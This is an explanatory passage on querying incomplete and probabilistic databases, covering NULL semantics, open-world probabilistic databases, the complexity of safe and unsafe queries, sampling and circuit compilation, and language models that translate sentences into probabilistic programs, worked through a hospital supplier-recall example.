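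Guagliardo and Libkin measured the problem on a standard business benchmark by blanking out entries at random and running queries with negation. Every query they tested returned some uncertain answers, even when only 0.5% of the entries that could be blank were blank. For some queries, nearly all the answers were uncertain. They then rewrote the queries to return only certain answers, at the risk of missing some. Half of the rewritten queries took less than 4% longer than the originals. Others took two to four times as long, and a few were over a thousand times faster because the originals had spent most of their time looking for wrong answers. In these tests, the rewritten queries missed none of the certain answers that the originals found.

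All this assumes that a blank stands for a value that exists. *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 175 database users and researchers. Nearly all agreed that `NULL` can mean "not applicable", but only a quarter thought this was its only meaning. Most thought it could also stand for an unknown value. A blank in the column for a recall's end date could therefore mean that the recall is still in force, or that it ended and nobody entered the date. Adding probabilities to a database doesn't necessarily resolve this. ProvSQL, a probabilistic extension for databases, keeps `NULL` as `NULL` in every possible world and does not treat it as an unknown value.

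### Open-world data and closed-world queries

Certain answers allow for blank entries but still assume that no rows are missing. Under the open-world assumption, rows may be missing too, and the officer's question then has almost no certain answers. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. The query has to return an empty list, because any winner may have a US citizenship that the data doesn't record.

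RDF, the standard format for graph data queried with SPARQL, has this open-world reading. So does OWL, a language for writing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with axioms that connect their terms. A program that reasons with OWL can conclude that hospital 3 received nothing from a recalled supplier only if other statements imply it, such as a statement that hospital 3 buys only from suppliers that are not under recall.

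SPARQL, however, can also ask the question in a closed-world way:

```sparql
SELECT ?h WHERE {
  ?h a :Hospital .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?s :shippedTo ?h .
    ?s :underRecall true .
  }
}
```

This returns hospitals 2 and 3 from the original data. *Feature:Negation*, a page by W3C's SPARQL working group, describes negation as "testing the absence of a match to a query pattern", which concerns the data and not the world. The documentation for *ARQ*, Apache Jena's SPARQL engine, carefully describes its example query as finding people "who have not stated that they know anyone", rather than people who know nobody. Similarly, the officer's query finds hospitals with no recorded delivery from a supplier with a recorded recall. A user who sees only the list could easily take it for the answer to the original question.

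### Giving unlisted facts a small probability

In an ordinary probabilistic database, each listed fact has a stated probability, and the closed-world assumption sets the probability of every unlisted fact to zero. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016) object in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* that a system that learns by Bayes' theorem could then never assign a new fact a probability above zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The zeros are also misleading because systems that extract facts from the web discard the less probable ones to save space. In one such system, NELL, 99% of the remaining facts have a probability above 0.91. Storing every fact is not feasible, since a probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would alone take up 196 exabytes.

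Ceylan and colleagues propose an open-world version of probabilistic databases with a threshold, λ. A λ-completion keeps the listed probabilities and gives each unlisted fact a probability between 0 and λ. The answer to a query is the interval between its lowest and highest probability over all λ-completions. Setting λ to 0 restores the closed-world assumption for unlisted facts, and setting it to 1 allows them any probability.

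In the earlier example with seven uncertain facts, Shipped(b,1) was unlisted and counted as false. Combining the separate chances for a and b gave a probability of 0.37 that some recalled supplier shipped somewhere. If λ is 0.1 and Shipped(b,1) is the only unlisted fact, the chance that b shipped to at least one hospital can rise from 0.5 to 0.55, so the answer becomes the interval 0.37–0.377.

For "hospital 1 received nothing from a recalled supplier", let p be the probability of Shipped(b,1). Supplier a is under recall with probability 0.4 and shipped to hospital 1 with probability 0.5, and b is under recall with probability 0.2, so the answer is:

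(1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × p) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.2p)

This is 0.80 if p is 0 and 0.784 if p is 0.1. The closed-world answer is the lowest value in the interval for a question about what happened and the highest for a question about what did not happen, so it errs towards "nothing happened" in both cases.

Both intervals are easy to find because the unlisted fact can change each answer in only one direction. In a query that combines positive and negative conditions, one unlisted fact may help satisfy one condition and violate another, so the engine may have to search combinations of 0 and λ. Ceylan and colleagues prove that some queries that are easy to compute under the closed-world assumption become NP-complete without it.

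### Who chooses λ

If a system discards every fact below a certain probability, that cut-off is the natural choice for λ. A hospital's delivery table has no such cut-off, so someone has to estimate how often deliveries go unrecorded. Suppose the officer checks the paper delivery notes for 200 supplier–hospital pairs with no delivery on record and finds deliveries for six of them. The average is 3%, but λ has to be an upper limit for every pair. If one hospital seldom files its notes, 3% is too low for that hospital, and a λ high enough to cover it makes the interval too wide for the others.

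The intervals also widen quickly as the number of unlisted facts grows. Suppose the officer adds 1,000 suppliers with no recalls and no deliveries to hospital 1 on record. With λ still at 0.1, each supplier has a probability of up to 0.1 of being under recall, and likewise of having shipped to hospital 1. The interval for "hospital 1 received nothing from a recalled supplier" then grows from 0.784–0.80 to 0.00003–0.80, which is too wide to be useful.

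*On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) therefore adds limits on averages. If the officer knows that the average probability of a recall among the 1,000 suppliers is at most 1%, the lower end rises to about 0.29. This is better but still very cautious, because the calculation concentrates the recalls on as few suppliers as λ allows and assumes that all of them may have shipped to hospital 1. In the paper's own example, with a population of 500, the upper limit for the probability that some scientist lives in Springfield is still 0.96, even when the average probability is limited to 5% for being a scientist and 0.5% for living in the town. Such limits can also make some easy queries hard to compute.

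Both versions assume a fixed list of objects, so they leave out unknown suppliers. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2019) allows for infinitely many possible objects and values. In its example, an office thermometer has never recorded a temperature between 20.2 and 20.5 °C. With a finite list of readings, the database would treat such a temperature as impossible, although it is only missing from the data.

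A single λ can't be the probability of each of infinitely many independent facts, because infinitely many of them would then be true. Grohe and Lindner (2022), in *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases*, prove that the probabilities must have a finite sum. For example, the first unknown supplier might have shipped to hospital 1 with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0.05, and so on, halving each time. These probabilities add up to 0.2, and the chance that at least one of these suppliers shipped there is about 0.19. Someone still has to choose how fast the probabilities fall, and the data contain little evidence about suppliers that don't appear in them.

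### Timetables, medical records and general knowledge

The closed-world assumption suits a flight timetable because the airline decides which flights exist and has a strong reason to list them all. In a medical record, the assumption may suit some fields and not others. If the hospital pharmacy has no record of giving a patient penicillin, it probably didn't. But an empty allergy list may mean that nobody asked, so a safe record needs a separate entry for "no known allergies".

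Records of general knowledge have far more gaps. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million people in Wikidata as of 6 August 2026. Wikidata is an open knowledge base that stores structured data for Wikipedia.

| Recorded fact | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 80.3% |
| Citizenship | 38.3% |
| Place of birth | 36.1% |
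| Ethnic group | 1.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.2% |

Almost two-thirds of these people have no recorded birthplace, although everyone was born somewhere. Filling the gaps with a default value doesn't work well either. Of the people with a recorded sexual orientation, 24.5% are heterosexual. Counting everyone without a record as heterosexual raises the share to 99.85%, compared with about 88% in the surveys that Kronk used for comparison. Editors probably record sexual orientation mostly when it is unusual, so the gaps are far from random.

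Wikidata's coverage varies by property. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports coverage of about 98–100% for basic facts such as party and date of birth among 4,325 speakers, but only about 24% for where they were educated. A closed-world query for speakers without a party would therefore be fairly reliable, but one for speakers without a formal education would return about three-quarters of all the speakers.

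Because completeness varies so much, Razniewski and colleagues recommend treating some parts of a knowledge base as closed and others as open. One simple rule is to assume that a list is complete if it has at least one entry. This works well for birthplaces, since each person has only one, but poorly for deliveries. A safer method is a completeness assertion, a statement that a particular part of the data has no gaps. If the officer can confirm that the recall list is complete and that the table includes every delivery to hospitals 1 and 2, the system can conclude from the original data that hospital 2 received nothing from a recalled supplier. For hospital 3, it should answer "unknown" until someone finds the delivery notes.

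## The computational cost of exact probabilistic answers

Even with complete data, an engine may take impossibly long to compute an exact probability. The officer's question is hard in this way, although it has only three conditions. Questions that look almost the same can be easy, even on a large database.

### Adding up possible worlds

When facts are independent, the probability of a possible world is a product with one factor per fact. The factor is p if the fact is true in that world and 1 − p if it is false. The world in which only Recalled(a), Shipped(a,2) and Outbreak(2) are true has the probability

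0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0168

An engine could list all the worlds and add up the probabilities of those in which the query is true. That works for the 128 worlds of the supplier example, but each additional uncertain fact doubles the number of worlds. A hundred facts have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ worlds, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

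### A question with a shortcut

"Did a recalled supplier ship anywhere?" leaves out the outbreak:

∃x∃y (Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y))

An engine can answer this one supplier at a time. Supplier a shipped to at least one hospital with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and supplier b with probability 0.5. The two suppliers have no facts in common, so the engine can multiply the chances that neither fits the description:

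1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.75)(1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.37

The work grows only in proportion to the number of facts, so a million possible deliveries take about a million steps.

Both of supplier a's supplier–hospital pairs depend on Recalled(a), so if the rumour of that recall is false, both pairs fail together. Treating all three pairs as independent, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, would incorrectly give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.424.

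Abo Khamis, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries*, express the correct method using two operations. "And" multiplies two probabilities, and "or" turns p and q into 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). In ordinary arithmetic, x(y + z) equals xy + xz, but the equivalent rule does not hold for these operations. Combining supplier a's deliveries first, then multiplying by the probability of the recall, gives 0.3, while multiplying first gives 0.36. The method therefore works only if the query allows an order in which every step combines independent events.

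### What the outbreak condition adds

The officer's full question has no such order. Going supplier by supplier fails because a and b may both have shipped to hospital 2, so both suppliers depend on Outbreak(2). Going hospital by hospital fails because both hospitals depend on Recalled(a).

The engine can still fix the set of hospitals with outbreaks, use the shortcut for that set, and add up the results:

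| Hospitals with an outbreak | Probability of this set | Probability that a recalled supplier shipped to one of them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.0240 |
| Only 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 | 0.1176 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.0666 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **0.2082** |

Four rows replace 128 worlds, but the number of rows doubles with every hospital that may have an outbreak, so thirty such hospitals need about a billion rows. The engine could instead use one row for each possible set of recalled suppliers. This gives the same total, but the number of rows then doubles with every possible recall. The sum is therefore manageable if there are few possible outbreaks or few possible recalls. With 20 possible recalls, it has about a million rows, regardless of the number of hospitals.

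The officer may not need the exact total. The probability for a single named hospital is again easy to compute: 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 for hospital 1 and 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168 for hospital 2. These numbers are probably more useful than the total, since they show which hospital to warn first. They also limit the total to at least 0.168. The total can be at most 1 − 0.94 × 0.832 ≈ 0.218, because the facts the two hospitals share make both events more likely or both less likely. With hundreds of hospitals, though, the limits can be far apart.

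### Counting and #P

To see why nobody has found a shortcut for the officer's question, suppose that all three deliveries are certain. The question is then whether this formula is true, where R stands for a recall and O for an outbreak:

(Rₐ ∧ O₁) ∨ (Rₐ ∧ O₂) ∨ (R_b ∧ O₂)

An assignment makes each of the four letters true or false, and it satisfies the formula if the formula comes out true. Finding a satisfying assignment is easy, since making every letter true works. Here 8 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula, but nobody knows a method for counting satisfying assignments that is always fast for long formulas of this shape.

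The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains such counting problems. *The Dichotomy of Evaluating Homomorphism-Closed Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (Amarilli and Ceylan, 2019) defines these as problems whose answer is the number of candidates that pass a test, where a computer can test any single candidate quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in #P. Problems in NP only require deciding whether at least one candidate passes. The count also settles that, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as those in NP.

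If each recall and each outbreak has a probability of ½, all 16 worlds are equally likely, so the probability of the query is 8/16, and multiplying it by 16 recovers the count. The same method works for any network of suppliers and hospitals. An engine that could answer the officer's question quickly on every database could therefore quickly count the satisfying assignments of every formula of this shape, which is #P-hard.

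Kenig and Suciu (2021) prove in *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem for Unions of Conjunctive Queries* that queries in the hard group stay #P-hard even if every fact has a probability of 0, ½ or 1, so rounding the probabilities to these values doesn't make the queries tractable.

### How wording decides the cost

A conjunctive query consists of conditions joined by "and", with "there is" in front. A union of conjunctive queries joins several of them by "or". Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved that, for each of these queries, either an engine can compute its probability in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data, or the problem is #P-hard. The polynomial-time queries are called safe. Dalvi and Suciu proved this dichotomy for single conjunctive queries in *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures*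 and extended it to unions in 2012. It also holds in the open-world version, where unlisted facts have small probabilities.

A conjunctive query that uses each relation only once is safe if it is hierarchical and #P-hard otherwise. It is hierarchical if, for any two variables, the sets of conditions in which they occur either have nothing in common or one set contains the other.

The query "Did a recalled supplier ship anywhere?" is safe because x occurs in *Recalled* and *Shipped*, and y occurs only in *Shipped*, so x's list of relations contains y's. The officer's question is #P-hard because x occurs in *Recalled* and *Shipped*, and y occurs in *Shipped* and *Outbreak*, so the lists overlap but neither contains the other.

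| Conditions | Probability in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) | 0.370 | Polynomial |
| Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) ∧ Outbreak(y) | 0.208 | #P-hard |
| Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) ∧ Outbreak(z) | 0.266 | Polynomial |
| Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,2) ∧ Outbreak(2) | 0.168 | Polynomial |
| Recalled(x) ∧ Shipped(x,y) ∧ Shipped(u,v) ∧ Outbreak(v) | 0.229 | #P-hard |

The third row is the near miss, a wrong translation that differs from the officer's query by one letter. It is easy to compute, while the correct query is hard, so a system that drops candidate parses that take too long may discard the correct query and keep the wrong one.

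The last row means "Did a recalled supplier ship anywhere, and did a hospital with an outbreak receive anything?" It uses *Shipped* twice, so the simple test doesn't apply. The query would pass that test, but Dalvi and Suciu prove that it is #P-hard. The first half has to be calculated by supplier and the second half by hospital, but both depend on the same deliveries. Even "Did a company deliver to a company that delivered to another?", which repeats a single relation, is #P-hard. The full test for repeated relations is much more complicated, but a program can run it on the query alone, without the data.

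### Whether the hard queries will stay hard

Nobody has proved that #P-hard problems have no fast solution, and AI systems have recently settled several old, closely related questions. In October 2026, internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each join three simple statements with "or". Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

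The negation of the officer's question has exactly this form. It is the claim that, for every possible delivery, the supplier is not under recall, or the delivery did not happen, or the hospital has no outbreak. Even so, the result won't speed up any real query. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

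A month later, both companies proved a result in the other direction: no calculation made only of additions and multiplications can find the permanent of a square table of numbers in a polynomial number of steps. The permanent is found by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. Computing it is one of the hardest problems in #P. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, however, and Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that they might still solve #P problems in polynomial time.

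Unsafe queries can't all be answered exactly in polynomial time if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time method. It was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives it a probability of 96%. Designers of world models can therefore expect unsafe queries to remain slow in the worst case, and have reason to look for ways around them.

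### Estimating the answer by sampling

The simplest way to avoid exact computation is to draw worlds at random. The engine makes each fact true or false according to its probability, runs the query as on an ordinary database, and repeats. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for the officer's question will usually be within 0.008 of the true 0.208, and this margin doesn't depend on the number of facts. Dalvi and Suciu's system, MystiQ, used an exact method for safe queries that had no repeated relations, and used sampling for the rest. The exact method took seconds and sampling took minutes.

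This method needs many draws to estimate the probability of a rare event. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 draws will almost certainly not include the event, and reducing the typical error to 10% of the true value would take about 100 million draws.

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a better method in 1983. It starts from a list of all the ways in which the query could be true. The officer's question has three:

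| Supplier and hospital | Probability of recall, delivery and outbreak |
|---|---|
| a and 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| a and 2 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| b and 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

These add up to 0.24, which is too high because several of them can hold in the same world. Sampling corrects for the overlap:

1. Pick one of the three pairs at random, with a chance proportional to its probability.
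2. Make its three facts true, and draw all the other facts as usual.
3. Count how many of the pairs now meet all three conditions, and record 1 divided by that number.

The estimate is the average of the recorded numbers multiplied by 0.24. Here the average approaches 0.8675, so the estimate approaches 0.24 × 0.8675 = 0.2082. No draw is wasted, because the query is true in every world the method produces. The number of draws needed depends on the length of the list and the desired precision, but not on how rare the event is. For a list of 1,000 ways, about 1.1 million draws are enough to come within 10% of the true value in 95% of runs.

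The guarantee limits error relative to the size of the answer, which makes it less useful for negations. Suppose the chance that a recalled supplier shipped to a hospital with an outbreak is 0.9999. An estimate within 1% of this could put the chance that none did anywhere from 0 to about 0.01, although the true value is 0.0001.

The method also needs the list, and some queries don't have a usable one. For a query about a chain of deliveries of any length, the number of possible routes can grow exponentially. Queries with "every" or "not" may lead to formulas that join many "or" conditions by "and", as in 3-SAT. No sampling method with such a guarantee is likely to exist for all of these formulas, because an estimate within 10% of the true count would distinguish zero from one and so show whether the formula has a solution.

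Sampling also gives up a little of the coherence that makes formal queries attractive. If an engine estimates the probabilities of a statement and its negation in separate runs, the two estimates will rarely sum to exactly 1. The engine should instead estimate one and subtract it from 1 to get the other.

### Compiling the query into a circuit

An engine can often get the exact answer by splitting the problem into a few well-chosen cases. For the officer's question, it is enough to split on Outbreak(2) and then on Recalled(a):

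```
Outbreak(2) false:                       0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06
Outbreak(2) true, Recalled(a) true:
    1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.6175
Outbreak(2) true, Recalled(a) false:     0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Total: 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 0.6175 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.2082
```

Programs called knowledge compilers look for such splits automatically and store the result as a circuit. In this circuit, the alternatives of an "or" can never be true together, and the parts of an "and" share no facts. The engine can therefore replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. If the officer later raises the probability of Recalled(a) to 0.6, the same circuit gives 0.282 without another search. However, the circuit may be exponentially large.

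*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a PostgreSQL extension that records, as a formula, which facts each answer depends on. If every fact occurs only once in the formula, the extension computes the probability directly. If not, it checks whether the formula's structure is close to a tree, which also allows a fast calculation. It runs a knowledge compiler only if both attempts fail.

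They tested it with 29 queries on a standard business benchmark, giving every row of the tables a probability of 0.5. With one gigabyte of data and 64 gigabytes of memory, it finished 26 queries and ran out of memory on the other three, including one that joined eight tables. For most of the 26, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the data, up to ten gigabytes. MayBMS, an older system with special methods for safe queries, was faster on three of four safe queries and took about the same time on four unsafe ones.

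An unsafe query may therefore not be slow on an organisation's own data, because #P-hardness concerns the worst possible data. But the benchmark imitates a wholesaler's records, where each order line belongs to one order and one supplier. The officer's deliveries link many suppliers to many hospitals, so the facts overlap more, and the same software might perform considerably worse.

### Data with a convenient shape

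If 100 hospitals fall into 20 regional groups of five and no two groups share a supplier, the sum over outbreaks needs 20 × 32 = 640 rows instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Treewidth, which generalises this idea, is low if the data splits into small pieces that overlap in only a few places and connect like the branches of a tree. Kenig and Suciu cite a proof that any query takes polynomial time if the treewidth stays below a fixed limit.

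Symmetry helps too. Suppose that all m suppliers have the same probability r of being under recall, all n hospitals the same probability o of an outbreak, and all pairs the same probability s of a delivery. Then only the number of recalled suppliers, i, and the number of hospitals with outbreaks, j, matter, and the answer to the officer's question is

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ C(m,i) rⁱ(1 − r)^(m−i) · C(n,j) oʲ(1 − o)^(n−j) · (1 − s)^(i·j)

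C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i suppliers out of m. With 100 suppliers and 100 hospitals, the sum has 10,201 terms. But this only works if the model contains no information that distinguishes one supplier from another, and the officer has little reason to consult such a model.

Some databases contain uncertain facts that exclude each other. If a delivery note lacks the hospital's name, it may belong to hospital 1 or hospital 2, but not both. Such a group of alternatives is called a block. Suppose that two notes each belong to hospital 1 or 2, and a third belongs to hospital 2 or 3, with both options equally likely in each case. The probability that each hospital received exactly one delivery is ½ × ½ = 0.25, because the third note must belong to hospital 3 and the first two must belong to different hospitals.

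Kanellopoulos, Koutras and Pagourtzis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Class Probabilities in BID Probabilistic Databases*, prove that computing the probability of a complete tally like this is #P-hard. The problem remains #P-hard even if each note has only two equally likely hospitals and each hospital is an option for at most three notes. If each hospital is an option for at most two notes, the probability can be computed in polynomial time. They also show that sampling can approximate the probability with a guarantee, because the probability equals a permanent divided by a simple factor. Their result concerns complete tallies, not yes-or-no queries such as the officer's, but it shows that even a little uncertainty can make an exact answer hard to compute.

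### What axioms do to the cost

An ontology's axioms can turn an easy question into a hard one without changing its wording. "Is a recalled supplier under investigation?" has a single variable:

∃x (Recalled(x) ∧ Investigated(x))

This query is safe. Suppose someone then adds the axiom that any supplier that shipped to a hospital with an outbreak is under investigation. To answer the same question, the engine must now also look for a recalled supplier that shipped to such a hospital, which is the officer's #P-hard query. A user who sees only the short question would not know why the system had become slow.

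Axioms that apply repeatedly make exact answers even harder to compute. If every subsidiary of a recalled company is under recall, "Did a recalled company ship to hospital 2?" has to cover subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and so on without limit. Amarilli and Ceylan studied such queries on data whose relations link at most two things, as in a knowledge graph. They prove that a recursive query without negation is #P-hard unless it is equivalent to a finite union of conjunctive queries, and that the same is true of many queries combined with an ontology. The question whether goods reached a hospital "through any chain of suppliers" is therefore #P-hard when the deliveries are uncertain, even though recursive SQL answers it quickly when the deliveries are known.

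Such a query can still be feasible if the data has the right structure. Company ownership usually forms a tree, since most subsidiaries have one parent, so the question about recalled subsidiaries may be quite manageable. Delivery networks don't have such a simple structure.

### Whether two queries mean the same

An engine could avoid some of this computation by replacing a slow query with a faster one that always has the same answer. Testing whether two queries are equivalent in this way would also let a translator avoid asking the officer about candidate parses that don't differ in meaning. A solver can in principle do this test for formulas built only from "and", "or" and "not", but no program can do it for all first-order queries.

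No algorithm can decide, for every pair of first-order queries, whether they are equivalent, however fast the computer. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether some finite database makes it true. A program that could always test equivalence could decide this by comparing the formula with one that is always false.

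Conjunctive queries are an exception. One such query implies another if the variables of the second can be matched to those of the first so that every condition in the second becomes a condition in the first. Matching both y and z in the near miss to the officer's y turns its conditions into Recalled(x), Shipped(x,y) and Outbreak(y), which are all conditions in the officer's query, so the officer's query implies the near miss. The reverse does not hold, because the officer's y would have to match a variable that occurs in both Shipped and Outbreak, and the near miss has none, so the two queries are not equivalent.

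Queries are short, so this check is usually quick. For queries that mix "every" and "not", a translator often has to compare results on test databases instead, which can reveal a difference but never rule one out.

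## Questions written as probabilistic programs

In the supplier example, the facts are independent, so a delivery from a recalled supplier doesn't make an outbreak more likely. A probabilistic program can represent that kind of dependence. The program makes random choices, and each run produces one possible world. Other statements in the program enter evidence and specify which probability to compute, so the model of the world and the question are written in the same language. A language model can now write both, which lets people ask about situations that no database covers. But if the model of the world is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if the question is translated perfectly.

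### A program of five lines

This program, in the style of the language WebPPL, is about supplier a and hospital 1:

```javascript
var recalled = flip(0.4);
var shipped  = flip(0.5);
var outbreak = flip(recalled && shipped ? 0.9 : 0.15);
condition(outbreak);
return recalled;
```

`flip(0.4)` is true with probability 0.4. The third line makes an outbreak 90% likely if a recalled supplier shipped to the hospital and 15% likely otherwise. These numbers are invented, but they keep the overall probability of an outbreak at 0.3, as in the original table. The `condition` statement rules out every world without an outbreak, and the last line queries the probability that supplier a is under recall.

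The answer can be worked out by hand:

| Recalled | Shipped | Probability | Probability of an outbreak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| No | No | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| **Total** | | 1 | | **0.300** |

Supplier a is under recall in the first two rows, so the answer is (0.180 + 0.030) / 0.300 = 0.7. The outbreak raises the probability of a recall from 0.4 to 0.7. If the officer also confirms the delivery, adding this as a second condition leaves only the first and third rows, and the probability rises to 0.180 / 0.225 = 0.8. If the officer instead finds that nothing arrived from supplier a, the probability falls back to 0.4.

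An engine can get the same result by rejection sampling. It runs the program many times, throws away the runs that break a condition, and counts the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, about 300 would have an outbreak, and supplier a would be under recall in about 210 of those.

### From sentences to statements

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed a method called rational meaning construction. A language model translates sentences into statements of a probabilistic program, and an inference engine does the reasoning. The officer's program could come from sentences like these:

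| Sentence | Role | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Goods from a recalled supplier usually cause an outbreak | Definition | `outbreak = flip(recalled && shipped ? 0.9 : 0.15)` |
| Hospital 1 has an outbreak | Condition | `condition(outbreak)` |
| Is supplier a under recall? | Query | `return recalled` |

The paper's first example is a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote the basic program themselves. It gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which determines how often the player doesn't pull at full strength. A conversation then works as follows:

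1. The user types a sentence and marks it as a report or a question.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, receives the program, a few sample translations and the new sentence. It turns a report into a condition and a question into a query.
3. The engine collects 1,000 simulated tournaments that agree with all the reports so far, and evaluates the query in each.

The engine received reports that Josh had beaten Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. It then estimated that a newcomer called Gabe had a 23.90% chance of beating Josh. With 1,000 samples, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the decimals mean little. In the next part of the story, Gabe beats Josh. The engine then estimated Gabe's strength as higher if it also had the information that Josh is rarely lazy, and lower if Josh is often lazy. No one wrote a rule for this effect, which follows from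 the way strength and laziness together determine who wins.

Codex had to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three. Wong and colleagues call such choices arbitrary but reasonable. By the first definition, about 31% of players are pretty strong, but with a threshold of 70, 16% would be. In the officer's program, if Codex had translated "usually" as 0.6 instead of 0.9, the probability of a recall would have been 0.63 instead of 0.7.

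The translation also loses some of the meaning. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that the two cooperated well, but the translation records only that they lost.

The tug-of-war definitions that Codex wrote were short, such as a list of the players on the faculty team. The paper later uses language to add new concepts and build whole models. These are all worked examples, so they don't show how often such translations are right. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), one of the researchers, still argues for combining language models with probabilistic programs because intelligence involves far more than language.

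### A new model for each situation

A hand-written program can only answer questions about the variables its authors included. If someone reports that a player has hurt a shoulder, the original tug-of-war program has nowhere to put that fact. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore had a language model write a small program for each situation. They call the design a Model Synthesis Architecture. For a report that Kay won the first match but pulled a shoulder muscle, it works like this:

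1. **Parse.** The language model translates each report and question into a statement. The injury becomes a condition with a name like `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`, although nothing has defined that name yet.
2. **Background.** The model writes eight descriptions, in English, of what matters in this situation, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It then scores the descriptions, and the system keeps the best one.
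3. **Program.** The model writes a WebPPL program that defines every name used so far. In one such program, each player has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, which reduces the player's strength to 70% in later matches.
4. **Inference.** The engine answers the questions by rejection sampling.

The researchers tested this on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon. Each story included some results and eight questions, such as how strong a player was, how hard the player had tried in one match, and who would win the next. People gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were.

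| Experiment | What the story explained | Stories | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How strength, effort and results are connected | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only which variables matter | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new detail that another participant had made up | 9 | 20 |

The language model was Llama-3.1-70B. For comparison, the same model answered the questions without a program, either directly or after reasoning in text. The first two experiments also included a comparison with programs that the researchers had written by hand.

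The system's answers generally matched people's answers about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They were a better match than the language model's own answers in canoe racing and, by the widest margin, in the third experiment, where the story included a detail such as an injury or an energy drink. In the biathlon, the two did about equally well. The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprising results. When one athlete usually beat another but lost once, it sometimes rated the usual loser as stronger.

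These results are encouraging, but they measure how closely the answers match people's, and a world model has to be accurate. People's answers were also noisy, which makes them easier to match. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and the researchers expected newer reasoning models to do better at these questions, both with and without a program. They did not test which approach would improve more.

### Adding a learned model to SQL

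GenSQL takes the opposite approach, with one fixed model that answers many questions. Huot, Ghavami and colleagues (2024), in *GenSQL*, extended SQL so that a query can use a probabilistic model of a table as well as the table itself. A separate tool usually learns the model from data beforehand, although users can also write their own. The main additions are:

| Construct | What it does |
|---|---|
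| `PROBABILITY OF … UNDER` | Computes how probable something is according to the model |
| `GIVEN` | Conditions the model on evidence |
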